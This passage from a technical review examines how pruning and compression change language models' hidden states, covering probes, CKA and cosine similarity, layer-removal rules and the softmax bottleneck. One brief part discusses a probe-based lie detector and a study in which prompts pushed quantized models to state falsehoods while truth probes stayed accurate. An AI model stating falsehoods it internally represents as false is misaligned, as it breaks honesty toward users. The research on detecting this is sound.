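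All of these figures measure a lie detector built on Llama, which read the statements but was not asked whether they were true. Fu and colleagues tested Llama's own answers separately on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Pruning with Wanda reduced the share of questions on which the model preferred the best answer from 38.6% to 29.2%. The revised remedy raised this by 0.3 points, to 29.5%, although it had improved the detector by 3.0 points. Because the TruthfulQA questions differ from the probed statements, these results can't show whether the model misjudged the statements that the probe misclassified. Asking the pruned model to judge those statements would have been a better test.

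A probe for truth can be accurate even when the model's answers are false. *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025) used prompts that pushed quantized models to state falsehoods, and the probes were still close to 100% accurate in the upper layers.

### Using probes to decide where to cut

Probes can also guide compression. Ibanez-Lissen, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues (2025) used them in *LPASS* to choose how many layers to remove before fine-tuning a model to find security flaws in C and C++ code. They worked with a 24-layer version of BERT and an 18-layer Gemma model.

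In one study, researchers trained a probe at each layer to predict how complex a piece of code is, measured for instance by the number of independent paths through it. They chose to predict complexity because a user will not know in advance which code is vulnerable. The probes are small neural networks, although the paper's title calls them linear. The researchers then found the layer with the best overall probe accuracy and deleted all the layers above it, 13 in Gemma and 8 in BERT.

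After fine-tuning, the pruned BERT stayed within half a point of its original accuracy on all three datasets. The pruned Gemma scored 2.2 and 2.7 points higher than the unpruned model on two datasets and 1.2 points lower on the third, but the researchers also fine-tuned it with looser limits on its weight updates (rank 1,024, against 256 for the unpruned model).

It's less clear that the probes helped. Removing two more layers from this version of Gemma lowered its accuracy by another 3 to 10 points, but this doesn't show whether removing fewer layers would have been better. Removing layers at random was much worse, and Gemma lost at least 20% of its accuracy. But random removal also breaks up the sequence of layers, so it's a poor test of where to make a single cut. Trying every possible cut-off would have shown whether the one chosen using the probes was good.

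Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues also used the probes to forecast how well a model would detect flaws after fine-tuning:

forecast = probe accuracy + β

Here β is the average gap between probe accuracy and final performance on other datasets. For the uncompressed models, forecasts of F1 (which combines precision and recall) were off by an average of 4 or 6 points for BERT and 12 or 9 for Gemma, depending on the measure of code complexity. Errors were similar after layer removal.

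These errors look less impressive when compared with those of a forecast that uses no probe. Predicting each dataset's F1 as the average of the other two would have missed by about 4 points for BERT and 8 for Gemma. The comparison is rough because the published forecasts cover only the types of flaw common to all three datasets. Still, β is large (over 35 points for BERT), so most of the forecast comes from results on other datasets rather than the hidden states.

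Probes can also help repair pruned models. In *Restoring Pruned Large Language Models via Lost Component Compensation*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a probe for each attention head and used its accuracy to decide which heads to repair.

### When the information moves

Fu and colleagues retrained their probes on the pruned model. A retrained probe can show that information is present, but not that the model's later layers can use it, because those layers learned to use the information in its original form and have not adapted to a new one.

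A hypothetical model has hidden states with only two coordinates. In the dense model, the first coordinate encodes something irrelevant, such as tense, and the second encodes whether the subject is plural (1) or singular (−1). The output head scores "are" higher than "is" when the second coordinate is positive, and "is" higher when it is negative. In this example, pruning swaps the two coordinates and leaves the output head unchanged.

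| Subject | Dense hidden state | Pruned hidden state | Pruned model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | are (right) |
| Plural | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) | is (wrong) |
| Singular | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | are (wrong) |
| Singular | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) | is (right) |

If the four cases are equally common, the model is right half the time, which is no better than guessing. A frozen probe, fitted on the dense model, also uses the second coordinate and falls to 50%. A retrained probe uses the first coordinate and scores 100%. The pruned model has therefore lost the ability to make the verb agree, even though pruning destroyed no information.

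A partial move can be harmless. Let y stand for number and n for tense, each either 1 or −1. If the direction for number turns by an angle θ towards the first axis, the second coordinate becomes

y cos θ + n sin θ

Every answer is right until the angle passes 45 degrees, when n instead of y decides the sign and accuracy drops to 50%. So a steady change in geometry can leave accuracy unchanged for a long time and then sharply reduce it. In a real model, the drop would be more gradual because the interfering signals vary in strength.

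Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured a similar gap in real hidden states, though in unpruned models. They trained probes to identify the language of mathematics problems in 11 languages, then removed from the hidden states ten directions along which the languages differ. Probes retrained after the removal stayed above 99.7% accuracy in all four models. Without retraining, the original probes fell to between 24% and 36% in three models, where chance is about 9%, but stayed at 94.6% in the fourth, a distilled model from DeepSeek.

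In this experiment's controls, deleting ten random directions left frozen probes at 100%, but deleting high-variance directions, chosen without any information about language, also hurt them badly in the same three models. A frozen probe can therefore fail because compression disturbed the main directions of the hidden states in general, not the property in question. In causal tests, deleting a probe's direction does not delete the information, so *Refit the Probe* (2026) recommends fitting a new probe before drawing conclusions from such a deletion.

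Punglia and colleagues also edited hidden states while Qwen2.5-7B was generating its answers. Halving the component along ten language directions in the middle layers reduced the share of answers in the right language from 99.8% to 80.6%. The share fell even though the edit erased no information, since doubling the component again would undo it exactly.

How far pruning moves information in this way is largely an open question. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) gives some indirect evidence that Wanda leaves the overall layout in place. It used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds hidden states from a large set of learned directions, which was trained only on the dense Gemma 3 1B and not retrained after pruning. The autoencoder left 1.1% of the variance unexplained in the dense model and only 2.4% after Wanda had pruned the model to 50% sparsity. That rules out a wholesale swap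 of coordinates like the one in the example, but a few directions with little variance could still have been swapped, and an ability could depend on those.

If a linear probe retrained on the pruned model scores well, the information survived pruning, but the model may no longer be able to use it. If a probe trained on the original model and kept frozen also scores well, the information is still encoded in the same directions. The capability loss then more likely comes from later layers, which pruning has also damaged, or from something the probe does not measure.

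Low scores are harder to interpret. When a retrained probe fails, the information may be gone, but it may also be in a nonlinear form, at another token, or along a direction that the training topics did not reveal, as with the negated cities. When only the frozen probe fails, the later layers probably have the same problem as the probe, unless the model has been retrained. In that case they may have adapted, and the low score may be harmless. A frozen probe can be used on a distilled student with shorter hidden states only after the student's vectors are mapped to the teacher's size.

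### Answers the probe finds and the model misses

*SemanticFold* (Liu and Huang, 2026) compared a probe's answers with a compressed model's own, question by question. The compression came from a small trained network that merged the hidden states of some neighbouring tokens partway through the model, so that later layers had fewer to process. No weights were pruned, and the original layers and output head stayed the same. This is a useful parallel to pruning without retraining, because in both cases layers receive hidden states they have not adapted to.

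Liu and Huang merged hidden states after 6 of the 28 layers in Qwen3-1.7B, turning every 17 states into about 10. Accuracy fell by 5.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 9.8) on reasoning questions, such as working out a date or tracking shuffled objects, which the model answered by choosing among single-token candidates. Its predictions of ordinary text improved slightly, which they attribute mostly to the merging network's additional adjustment of the hidden states.

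The probe used the final hidden state, just before the output head. On the 300 questions in this part of the study, compression lowered the model's accuracy by 4.7 points and the retrained probe's by 1.0. The compressed model got 50 questions wrong that the original model had answered correctly, and the probe got 22 of them right. For a second model, SmolLM2-1.7B, the probe got 13 of 22 such questions right.

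These numbers fit the axis example, but they don't prove the same thing happened. The confidence interval for the probe runs from a loss of 6.0 points to a gain of 3.7, so its accuracy may have fallen as much as the model's. Because each task has only a few possible answers, some of the 22 are lucky guesses. The model may also have developed a bias towards one option, which a second decoder fitted to the candidate scores would reveal.

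The opposite pattern also occurs, where a model loses much of what a probe measures but evidently does not need it. In the larger Qwen3-8B, under milder merging, the probe's AUROC fell by 0.084 (confidence interval 0.055 to 0.113), while the model's accuracy fell by 2.3 points, too little to distinguish from no change. *Understanding the Physics of Key-Value Cache Compression for LLMs through Attention Dynamics* (Ananthanarayanan, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2026) reports something similar for compression of the key-value cache, which stores a model's attention data about earlier tokens. Moderate compression substantially degraded the model's internal representations but left its task accuracy largely intact.

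For models with pruned weights, some of the best evidence that answers survive comes from changing the decoding method rather than from probes. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) examined 560 questions that pruned models got wrong under greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. Beam search, which tracks five candidate answers at once, found the right answer for 20.2% of them, and drawing ten random samples found it for 30.2%. In those cases, the model's own output head could still produce the answer from the hidden states but ranked it too low. Ten samples also give a model ten chances to guess correctly, so 30.2% somewhat overstates how many answers it retained. The remaining 70% could be answers the model lost or ones it ranked too low for ten samples to find.

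## Measuring how similar two models' layers are

A similarity score summarizes in one number how closely a pruned model's hidden states match the dense model's, or how closely the hidden states after a layer match those before it. Unlike a linear probe, which tests for one property chosen in advance, it needs no labels and compares the hidden states as a whole. Cosine similarity compares vectors token by token, while centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares how the inputs relate to one another in each set of hidden states. Both scores mostly reflect the largest components of the hidden states, so they can stay close to 1 while a model loses an ability.

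### Cosine similarity

The cosine similarity of two vectors x and y is their dot product divided by their lengths:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ × ‖y‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. To compare a pruned model with the dense model, researchers run the same text through both, compute the cosine similarity for each token at a given layer and average the results. This works only if the vectors have the same number of coordinates and the coordinates mean the same thing in both models.

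Hidden states in large language models have a few very large coordinates, which can produce a high cosine similarity by themselves. Suppose two hidden states have 4,096 coordinates, of which four equal 100 in both vectors and the rest are 1 or −1, chosen at random independently for each vector. The cosine similarity is then about 0.91, even though the two vectors are unrelated in the other 4,092 coordinates.

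### Linear CKA, step by step

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed centered kernel alignment (CKA) to compare networks whose coordinates do not correspond. Linear CKA starts from two matrices, X for the dense model and Y for the pruned one, whose rows are the models' hidden states for the same n inputs.

1. Centre the data by subtracting each column's mean, so that every coordinate averages zero over the inputs.
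2. Form the matrices of pairwise products, K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. The entry K_ij is the dot product of the dense model's hidden states for inputs i and j, and L_ij is the same for the pruned model.
3. Compare the matrices by multiplying each entry of K by the matching entry of L and adding up the results.
4. Normalise the sum so that identical matrices score 1.

In one formula:

CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij²)

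CKA is the cosine similarity of K and L, with each matrix treated as one long list of numbers. Both matrices are n by n whatever the length of the hidden states, so CKA can compare a student with a wider teacher without a linear map between them.

Rotating all of a model's hidden states doesn't change their dot products, so it doesn't change CKA. Multiplying them all by the same number has no effect either, because the normalisation cancels it. These properties are useful for comparing separately trained networks, which may have learned much the same thing along different axes. Kornblith and colleagues argue that a similarity score should not be unaffected by more changes than these. They prove that a score unaffected by every invertible linear map, including maps that stretch some directions and shrink others, cannot distinguish any two sets of hidden states when the inputs' vectors are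 linearly independent, which requires at least as many coordinates as inputs.

If pruning only rotates a model's hidden states, CKA between the original and pruned states stays at exactly 1. The later layers and output head do not rotate with them, so the output head may no longer be able to map the states to the right tokens.

### A lost feature that barely changes the score

Suppose the hidden states have two uncorrelated features, tense with a variance of 100 and grammatical number with a variance of 1. Four kinds of sentence are equally common: past plural (10, 1), past singular (10, −1), present plural (−10, 1) and present singular (−10, −1). Pruning sets the number feature to zero and leaves tense unchanged.

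The data are already centred. In the dense model, the dot products of the past plural state with the four states are 101, 99, −99 and −101. After the deletion they are 100, 100, −100 and −100. The other rows of K and L contain the same numbers in a different order or with the signs reversed. The products of corresponding entries in K and L sum to 160,000. The normalising term is √(160,016 × 160,000), or about 160,008, so CKA is 0.99995.

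For two uncorrelated features with variances v₁ and v₂, deleting the second gives

CKA = v₁ / √(v₁² + v₂²)

The similarity score weights each feature by the square of its variance, so a feature with a hundredth of another's variance has only a ten-thousandth of its weight. If the smaller feature encodes grammatical number, losing it barely changes the score, but neither a probe nor the output head can then do better than guess between "is" and "are".

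The table compares this deletion with swapping the two coordinates, as in the earlier example of information that moves.

| Change to the hidden states | Mean cosine | CKA | Frozen probe for number | Retrained probe for number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Delete the number feature | 0.995 | 0.99995 | 50% | 50% |
| Swap the two coordinates | 0 | 1 | 50% | 100% |

If the output head stays the same, the model fails equally badly after the swap and after the deletion. Cosine similarity detects the swap but barely detects the deletion, and CKA detects neither. Combining the two scores would not help detect the deletion, which is the case where information is lost.

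### How similarity became a pruning rule

Researchers also use similarity within a single model to decide which layers to remove. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, score each layer by its Block Influence, the same measure that Muralidharan and colleagues call Block Importance:

BI = 1 − average over tokens of cos(layer input, layer output)

They ran unlabelled text through each model, scored its layers and deleted the lowest-scoring ones, without retraining. Removing 10 of the 40 layers of Llama 2 13B lowered its MMLU score from 55.0% to 52.2% according to the paper's introduction, or to 54.7% according to its main results table. Llama 2 7B kept 86% of its average score on 13 benchmarks after losing nine of its 32 layers.

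That average understates the loss. On two of the 13 benchmarks, the dense model already scored no better than guessing, so removing layers could hardly lower its score. On XSum, which requires the model to write a summary, the score fell from 19.40 to 0.67. In a quantized version of the same model, removing nine layers left MMLU accuracy at 43% but raised perplexity from 8 to 41.

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, remove a block of consecutive layers instead. For a block of n layers starting at layer ℓ, they compute the angular distance between the vector entering the block and the vector leaving it:

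d = (1/π) × arccos(cos(x_ℓ, x_ℓ+n))

The distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 0.5 for vectors at right angles. The method uses only the last token of each text, because only that token's hidden state depends on the whole text. It deletes the block with the smallest average distance and then "heals" the model with a small amount of fine-tuning.

MMLU accuracy stayed nearly flat as more layers were removed, then dropped abruptly to chance. The drop came after about 45% to 55% of the layers were removed in Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in Qwen models. The distances were generally smallest among the deeper layers, apart from the last one. Gromov and colleagues conclude that current models either make poor use of their deeper layers or store knowledge mainly in the shallow ones.

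Their own results limit the claim that deep layers are redundant. Besides the loss on GSM8K already described, Llama 2 70B's scores on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, began to fall as soon as they removed any layers. The deep layers may be unnecessary for answering exam questions but still needed for other tasks.

The success of the pruning is also weak evidence for the value of angular distance. Gromov and colleagues tried removing the deepest layers except the last, without measuring similarity. This worked poorly before healing, but after healing the results nearly matched those of the similarity-based method. The pruning worked mostly because the removed layers were deep, and fine-tuning repaired much of the damage from choosing them more crudely.

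*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) also provides evidence of redundancy that doesn't depend on the angle between input and output. It identifies attention heads that attend mostly to the marker at the start of the text. These heads are concentrated in deeper layers, and removing them barely changes accuracy.

### Why a small change can matter

Part of the similarity between deep layers is a side effect of how transformers add things up. Most current models rescale a layer's input before the layer processes it, so the size of what each layer adds stays roughly constant while the hidden state itself grows. If every layer added a vector of length 1 at right angles to the total so far, the hidden state would have length √L after L additions, and the next addition would leave a cosine of

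√(L / (L + 1))

between input and output. This is 0.71 after one addition and 0.98 after 30. Men and colleagues derive a similar pattern for models with random weights and take it as a reason to expect deep layers to matter less. But if even random weights produce it, a deep layer's low Block Influence partly reflects its position and says little about what it has learned.

By this argument, the last layer should be the most dispensable, but removing it from Llama 2 7B raised perplexity from 7.60 to 13.37. Almost all the damage came from losing its feedforward block, since removing that alone raised perplexity to 12.35, compared with 7.65 for removing only the attention. Men and colleagues suggest that this block works as part of the output head.

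A short vector added by a layer can easily change the next word. Suppose a late layer adds a vector of length 2 at right angles to a hidden state of length 100. The cosine between the layer's input and output is then 0.9998. Suppose also that the added vector points in the direction of the output head's row for "are" minus its row for "is", and that this difference has length 1. Ignoring the final rescaling, the added vector raises the logit of "are" relative to "is" by 2, which multiplies the odds of "are" over "is" by more than seven.

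Earlier in the model, a small change can also matter because later layers amplify it. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can make the pruning rule fail completely. For any labelled dataset without duplicate inputs, and any small positive number ε, there is a transformer that answers every question correctly and has one layer with a score of only ε, the lowest in the model. Deleting that layer makes every answer wrong. In the paper's construction, the layer makes a tiny change that later layers enlarge, while the other layers score high because they make large changes along coordinates that do not affect the answer.

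The constructed model shows only that the rule can fail. To see how often it fails in practice, Hinostroza and colleagues removed each of 28 middle layers from Pythia, Mistral and OLMo models and measured accuracy on ten datasets. The correlation between a layer's cosine score and the change in accuracy was −0.46 for Pythia, −0.23 for Mistral and −0.15 for OLMo. OLMo's layer 16 ranked among the least important by cosine score, but removing it lowered accuracy by an average of 66% and reduced accuracy on ARC-Challenge to chance.

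They also report that cosine similarity gave layers the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases. This figure exaggerates the problem because being off by one place counts as wrong, but ranking 28 layers at random would be wrong only slightly more often, 96.4% of the time. Under their stricter definition, 53.6% of cases were substantial errors.

The effect of removing a layer also depended heavily on the task. Without layer 14, OLMo lost about 41% of its accuracy on mathematics instructions and about 1% on programming instructions. Removing layer 23 raised Mistral's accuracy on the mathematics data by about 25%. Cosine scores ranked the layers similarly on every dataset, so they reflected little of this variation. When Hinostroza and colleagues chose layers by their measured effect on HellaSwag training questions, Llama 3 8B kept over 75% accuracy with 22% of its layers removed. Some of the damage to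 reasoning that Gromov and colleagues attributed to reduced depth may therefore come from removing the wrong layers.

Measuring similarity on inputs from the relevant domain is a possible remedy. Khaki, Safaei and Ginotra (2026), in *Understanding Pruning Regimes in Vision-Language Models through Domain-Aware Layer Selection*, computed separate cosine scores for mathematical and non-mathematical prompts in two Qwen vision-language models. Choosing layers this way helped most when they removed few layers. At the highest pruning level, spreading the deletions out could work better. All the models had some fine-tuning after pruning.

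In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026), Block Influence was better at choosing which layers to skip than a measure of how much each layer contributes to the model's effective depth. It is still useful as a quick first guess at which layers to try removing, but it is a poor guide to what a layer does. The same applies to CKA between neighbouring layers. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) points out that a high CKA score shows only that two layers have similar geometry, not that the later one leaves its input unchanged.

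### Testing the scores

One can test a similarity score by altering hidden states in a way known to matter and checking whether the score responds. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) did this in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* by deleting the principal components of BERT's hidden states step by step, starting with those of least variance. After each deletion, they compared the altered hidden states with the originals and trained a probe to classify the sentiment of film reviews.

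A difference counted as noticeable if it exceeded the average difference between BERT models trained from different random starting points. In BERT's last layer, the difference measured by CKA did not exceed this threshold until 97% of the components had been removed. By then, the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Two other measures responded earlier. Orthogonal Procrustes distance rotates one set of hidden states to match the other as closely as possible and adds up the squared distances that remain. Projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis (PWCCA) finds pairs of directions, one from each set, along which the inputs have the most strongly correlated values. The table also gives the rank correlation between each measure and differences in accuracy. A rank correlation of 1 means the measure orders the differences perfectly.

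| Test on BERT models | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components deleted before the change registers | 97% | about 85% | about 55% |
| Probe accuracy at that point | 63% | 70% | 75% |
| Correlation with probe accuracy when components are deleted | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Correlation with probe accuracy across layers | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Correlation with accuracy on misleading sentence pairs | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

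PWCCA has the opposite weakness to CKA, in that random differences can hide real ones. Measured by PWCCA, the seventh layer of a BERT model was less similar to the seventh layer of a separately trained copy than to any other layer of its own model. Procrustes distance was the most consistent of the three. On two harder tests, which measured how well fine-tuned models handled antonyms and numbers, no measure had a correlation above 0.25.

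Procrustes distance is more sensitive than CKA because it weights large components less heavily. In the example with tense and number, deleting number changes the distance by 0.5% of its range, which is about 100 times the relative change in CKA but still very small. Any score that weights directions by variance will have trouble detecting the loss of an ability that depends on a low-variance direction.

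CKA can also drop when nothing important has changed. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) took two well-separated clusters of 10,000 points each and moved one further away. The arrangement within each cluster stayed the same and the clusters remained separate, but CKA between the original and altered data quickly fell below 0.2. They then took real hidden states from an image classifier and shifted those of one class in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. CKA fell towards 0, while a single linear classifier still sorted both versions with over 90% accuracy.

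Moving a single point far enough has the same effect, even among 10,000. A point far from the rest dominates its model's matrix of pairwise products, so the other inputs hardly count. If the same input is an outlier in both models, it pushes CKA towards 1 instead. Davari and colleagues cite earlier work that traced high similarity between the late layers of large image networks to a few dominant images. In a language model, tokens with unusually long hidden states could distort CKA in either direction, so recomputing the score without them is a useful check.

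Davari and colleagues also retrained an image classifier to change the CKA between its layers while keeping its outputs the same. They could make all the layers look similar or dissimilar, and accuracy fell only from 85.9% to between 85.4% and 85.5%. Nobody prunes a model with this aim, and Davari and colleagues say that many applications may never encounter such changes. But the experiment shows that good performance requires neither a high nor a low CKA score.

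### Tokens and sample size

The choice of which tokens to compare can reverse the result. Men and colleagues average over every token, whereas Gromov and colleagues use only the last. Averaging can hide damage at the position that determines the answer. *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports high CKA in layer-pruned models that had stopped working, but the score depended on the token. With hidden states averaged over the text, the final layer of a half-pruned Llama 3 8B was most similar to layer 24 of the dense model. At the token where the model chooses its answer, it was most similar to layer 9.

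Small samples inflate CKA. If the hidden states of two models are independent random vectors with p coordinates, the score for n inputs is roughly

p / (p + n)

With 2,048 coordinates and nine inputs, two unrelated sets of hidden states score about 0.996. The vectors have so many coordinates that any two in the same set are almost at right angles, so the two matrices of pairwise products look alike. Even with 10,000 inputs, the score is still about 0.17. Real hidden states vary along far fewer directions than they have coordinates, so the inflation is usually smaller, but it doesn't disappear.

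For one baseline, Khaki and colleagues averaged the hidden states for each of nine types of prompt and computed CKA between neighbouring layers from those nine averages. With so few inputs, poor performance by a pruning method based on these scores would be little evidence about CKA itself.

The number of inputs needed depends on the data and the version of CKA. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), linear CKA and most variants gave stable results for image models with 10,000 images, but a variant that emphasises close neighbours needed 30,000. The estimator in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) sets the diagonals of the two matrices to zero. This removes each input's product with itself, the main source of the inflation, and allows results from small batches to be combined.

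### What CKA can support

CKA is good at matching layers of one network to the corresponding layers of another. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image networks with the same architecture from different random starting points. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another. Linear CKA identified the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and at most about 15% for methods based on canonical correlation. In transformers, CKA had no such lead, and several methods did reasonably well.

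CKA has also correctly identified redundant layers. In an image network made eight times deeper by repeating layers, it showed that more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one. Kornblith and colleagues checked this with a probe at each layer and found that accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network. The probes make the case convincing because they directly tested whether the later layers added anything useful for the task.

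CKA scores can show that one pair of layers is more alike than another, but no general rule connects a particular score with a particular loss of ability. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) benchmarked 24 similarity measures in *ReSi*. They explain that similarity has no single ground truth, since two networks can be alike in accuracy but differ in robustness or in the features they rely on. They therefore used six separate tests, such as whether a measure can distinguish networks trained on correct labels from networks trained on random ones. None of the six compares a model with a compressed copy of itself, so a measure could do well on all of them and still miss the damage from pruning.

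In *The Triangle of Similarity*, Sirikova and Chan (2026) removed the smallest weights from image models and tracked each pruned model's accuracy and its CKA with the original. The two fell together, but accuracy often fell much faster, especially in vision transformers. That difference depends partly on the scales, since a point of accuracy is not equivalent to a hundredth of CKA. The more useful result is that a model can already perform badly with a CKA above 0.8, and CKA often remained above that level at 40% sparsity. They also found that CKA and Procrustes distance disagreed substantially on 4 of 21 pairs of models.

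A CKA score for a pruned language model is most informative when it is computed at the token where the model answers, over many inputs that test the ability being studied, and compared with a reference value. The reference could be the CKA between the dense model and a copy with enough random weight noise to raise perplexity as much as pruning does. If the pruned model scores clearly lower, pruning has changed the main directions of its hidden states more than general damage would. If it scores the same, it may still have lost an ability that depended on a low-variance direction, because such directions barely affect CKA. Only a test aimed at that direction, such as a frozen probe, could detect the loss.

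## Width, rank and spread of the hidden states

Similarity scores compare two sets of hidden states, but researchers can also measure the width, rank and spread of a single set. Width is the number of coordinates in each vector, rank is the number of independent directions the vectors occupy, and spread is how far apart they lie. Compressed models might lose abilities because their hidden states can't hold enough information. Width seems to matter, particularly for factual knowledge, but rank and spread can both fall while a model gets better at a task.

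### The rank limit

Suppose a model with hidden width d processes N contexts. Stacking the final hidden states as rows gives an N × d matrix H. The output head is a V × d matrix W, where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Together, the logits form the matrix

L = HWᵀ

Each column of L holds one token's logits over all the contexts, and every column is a weighted sum of the same d columns of H. The rank of L therefore cannot exceed d. In Llama 3.1 8B, L has about 128,000 columns, but its rank is at most 4,096.

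Converting logits into log-probabilities subtracts one constant from every entry in each row of the matrix, which raises its rank by at most one. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) concludes that if the true log-probabilities form a matrix of rank greater than d + 1, a model with hidden states of width d must get the probabilities wrong in at least one context.

A model with two coordinates and four tokens shows what this rules out. Let the output head's rows be (0, 1) for "north", (0, −1) for "south", (1, 0) for "east" and (−1, 0) for "west". The logits of "north" and "south" always add up to zero, and so do those of "east" and "west". After the softmax,

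P(north) × P(south) = P(east) × P(west)

If the model gives "north" and "south" equal probability, neither can exceed 25%, so the model cannot represent a fifty-fifty choice between them. But it can give any single token a probability close to 1 if the hidden state is long and points towards that token.

Godey and Artzi (2026) prove in *Lost in Backpropagation* that this holds in general. With two or more coordinates, a model can match the correct probability of the most likely token in every context to any precision, however large the vocabulary. The rank limit therefore never forces a wrong answer under greedy decoding, although it can distort the probabilities of the alternatives. The proof does not cover how easily a model could learn such an arrangement. With 100,000 tokens around a circle, a tiny error in the hidden state would select a neighbouring token.

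The limit also cannot explain most losses from pruning, because only methods that shorten the hidden state tighten it.

### Small models and the softmax bottleneck

In *Why do small language models underperform?*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) used the rank limit to explain why some small models get worse late in training. The loss of Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters reached its minimum before the end of training and then rose. Pythia-160M's accuracy on the science questions of SciQ fell from 79.6% at its best checkpoint to 73.4% at its final one.

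To find out how many dimensions an output head needs, they fitted new heads of limited rank to the hidden states of several frozen, trained models. Perplexity rose noticeably when the rank fell below about 1,000, regardless of model size. They also estimated the dimensionality of language from counts of five-token sequences. A matrix of rank 1,000 to 2,000 halved the error in approximating the next-token probabilities, but the error became negligible only at a rank of 10,000 to 15,000. They acknowledge that their theorem connecting such errors to the loss gives only a weak bound. In practice, the loss grew slowly as the approximation got worse.

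The rank limit alone can't explain the late decline, because a model has the same width at its best and final checkpoints. Godey and colleagues point to training instead. In the small models, the singular values of the output head became increasingly even, then abruptly concentrated in a few directions around the time performance fell. The threshold of 1,000 suggests that the output head is not the main problem in most width-reduced language models, such as Nvidia's 4-billion-parameter version of Llama, whose hidden states have 3,072 coordinates.

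Godey and Artzi tested the bottleneck by training eight models from scratch. All had six layers and a hidden width of 4,096, but the rank of the output head varied from 32 to 4,096. Models with higher-rank heads always did better. The full-rank model matched the rank-32 model's final loss with a sixteenth of the training text, and its average benchmark score was 0.55 points higher than the rank-2,048 model's.

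They attribute the differences mainly to the gradient, the signal that determines how training changes the weights. The gradient travels back through the output head, but in existing models 95% to 99% of its norm lies in directions that the head cannot pass on. As further evidence, they trained a model on an artificial language in which each text repeats one symbol. Two dimensions are enough to represent the solution, but the model failed to learn it when the language had 131,072 symbols.

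Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, objects that a low-rank head limits the model's predictions as well as its gradients. He separated the two effects in a model with 2.26 million parameters and a hidden width of 96. Halving the rank of the gradient alone raised the validation loss by 0.059, compared with 0.180 for halving the rank of the head itself. The gradient's effect was also less certain, because its confidence interval included zero when he excluded the random seed used to tune the learning rate.

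The result on the artificial language also has a simpler explanation. Each symbol appeared about 300 times, but in only about five separate texts, which may have been too few to learn from. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) still describes the bottleneck as a limit on both what models can express and how well they train. Murugan's models are far too small to settle the question, but his results show that the gradient does not have to account for most of the harm from a low-rank head.

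### Predicting performance from width

Xu, Alazraki and Mandic (2025), in *How Can Representation Dimension Dominate Structurally Pruned LLMs?*, studied what happens when a trained model becomes narrower. They used SliceGPT, a method that rotates the hidden states and deletes the directions with the least variance, on Llama 3 8B Instruct and Phi-3 Mini. If s is the share of the width removed, their formula for perplexity is

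ln(PPL₀) / ln(PPL) = 1 − s

where PPL₀ is the dense model's perplexity and PPL the pruned model's. For a dense model with a perplexity of 8, the formula predicts 16 after removing a quarter of the width and 64 after removing half.

The measured perplexities fell close to a straight line with a slope of −1.08 and an intercept of 0.96, compared with the predicted −1 and 1. Perplexity depends exponentially on the left-hand side, so these small deviations have a larger effect on it. In the example, the fitted line gives a perplexity of about 20 after removing a quarter of the width, rather than the predicted 16.

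The theory behind the formula is much weaker than the fit. Xu and colleagues assume that the entropy of the hidden states is proportional to their width and that perplexity is 2 to the power of this entropy. By that reasoning, cutting the width would lower perplexity, but they observed that it raised perplexity, as the formula predicts. The formula is best treated as an empirical rule for two models and one pruning method.

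For accuracy, they tried several logarithmic expressions and kept the one that fitted best. The fitted lines amount to

accuracy ≈ dense accuracy × exp(−a × s)

with a different slope a for each test. The table also includes the small intercepts of the fitted lines when calculating how much accuracy remains.

| Test | Answer options | Slope a, Llama | Slope a, Phi | Accuracy kept at three quarters of the width (Llama / Phi) |
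|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 4 | 2.14 | 1.84 | 61% / 66% |
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 2.02 | 1.88 | 56% / 62% |
| WinoGrande | 2 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 79% / 83% |
| PIQA | 2 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 79% / 81% |

The slopes differ by up to a factor of three, but much of the difference is probably due to guessing, which keeps scores higher on the tests with two options.

The formula has the same form as Wang and Bagci's. The share of width removed represents the strength of the damage, and the slope represents the task's fragility. But Xu and colleagues had to test pruned models on each benchmark to find its slope. So width can help predict how much a model loses overall, but not which abilities it loses.

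### A width sweep in distilled students

In *Train What You Deploy*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) distilled Llama 3.2 3B into students of five widths. Their method builds on Low-Rank Clone, which uses trained matrices to project the teacher's weights into a narrower model but keeps the full number of neurons in each feedforward block. The students had the same teacher and loss function, and trained on the same 10 billion tokens of text. The table gives the students' accuracy on MMLU and their average over nine tests, including MMLU.

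| Hidden width | Nine-test average | MMLU | MMLU above guessing, relative to teacher |
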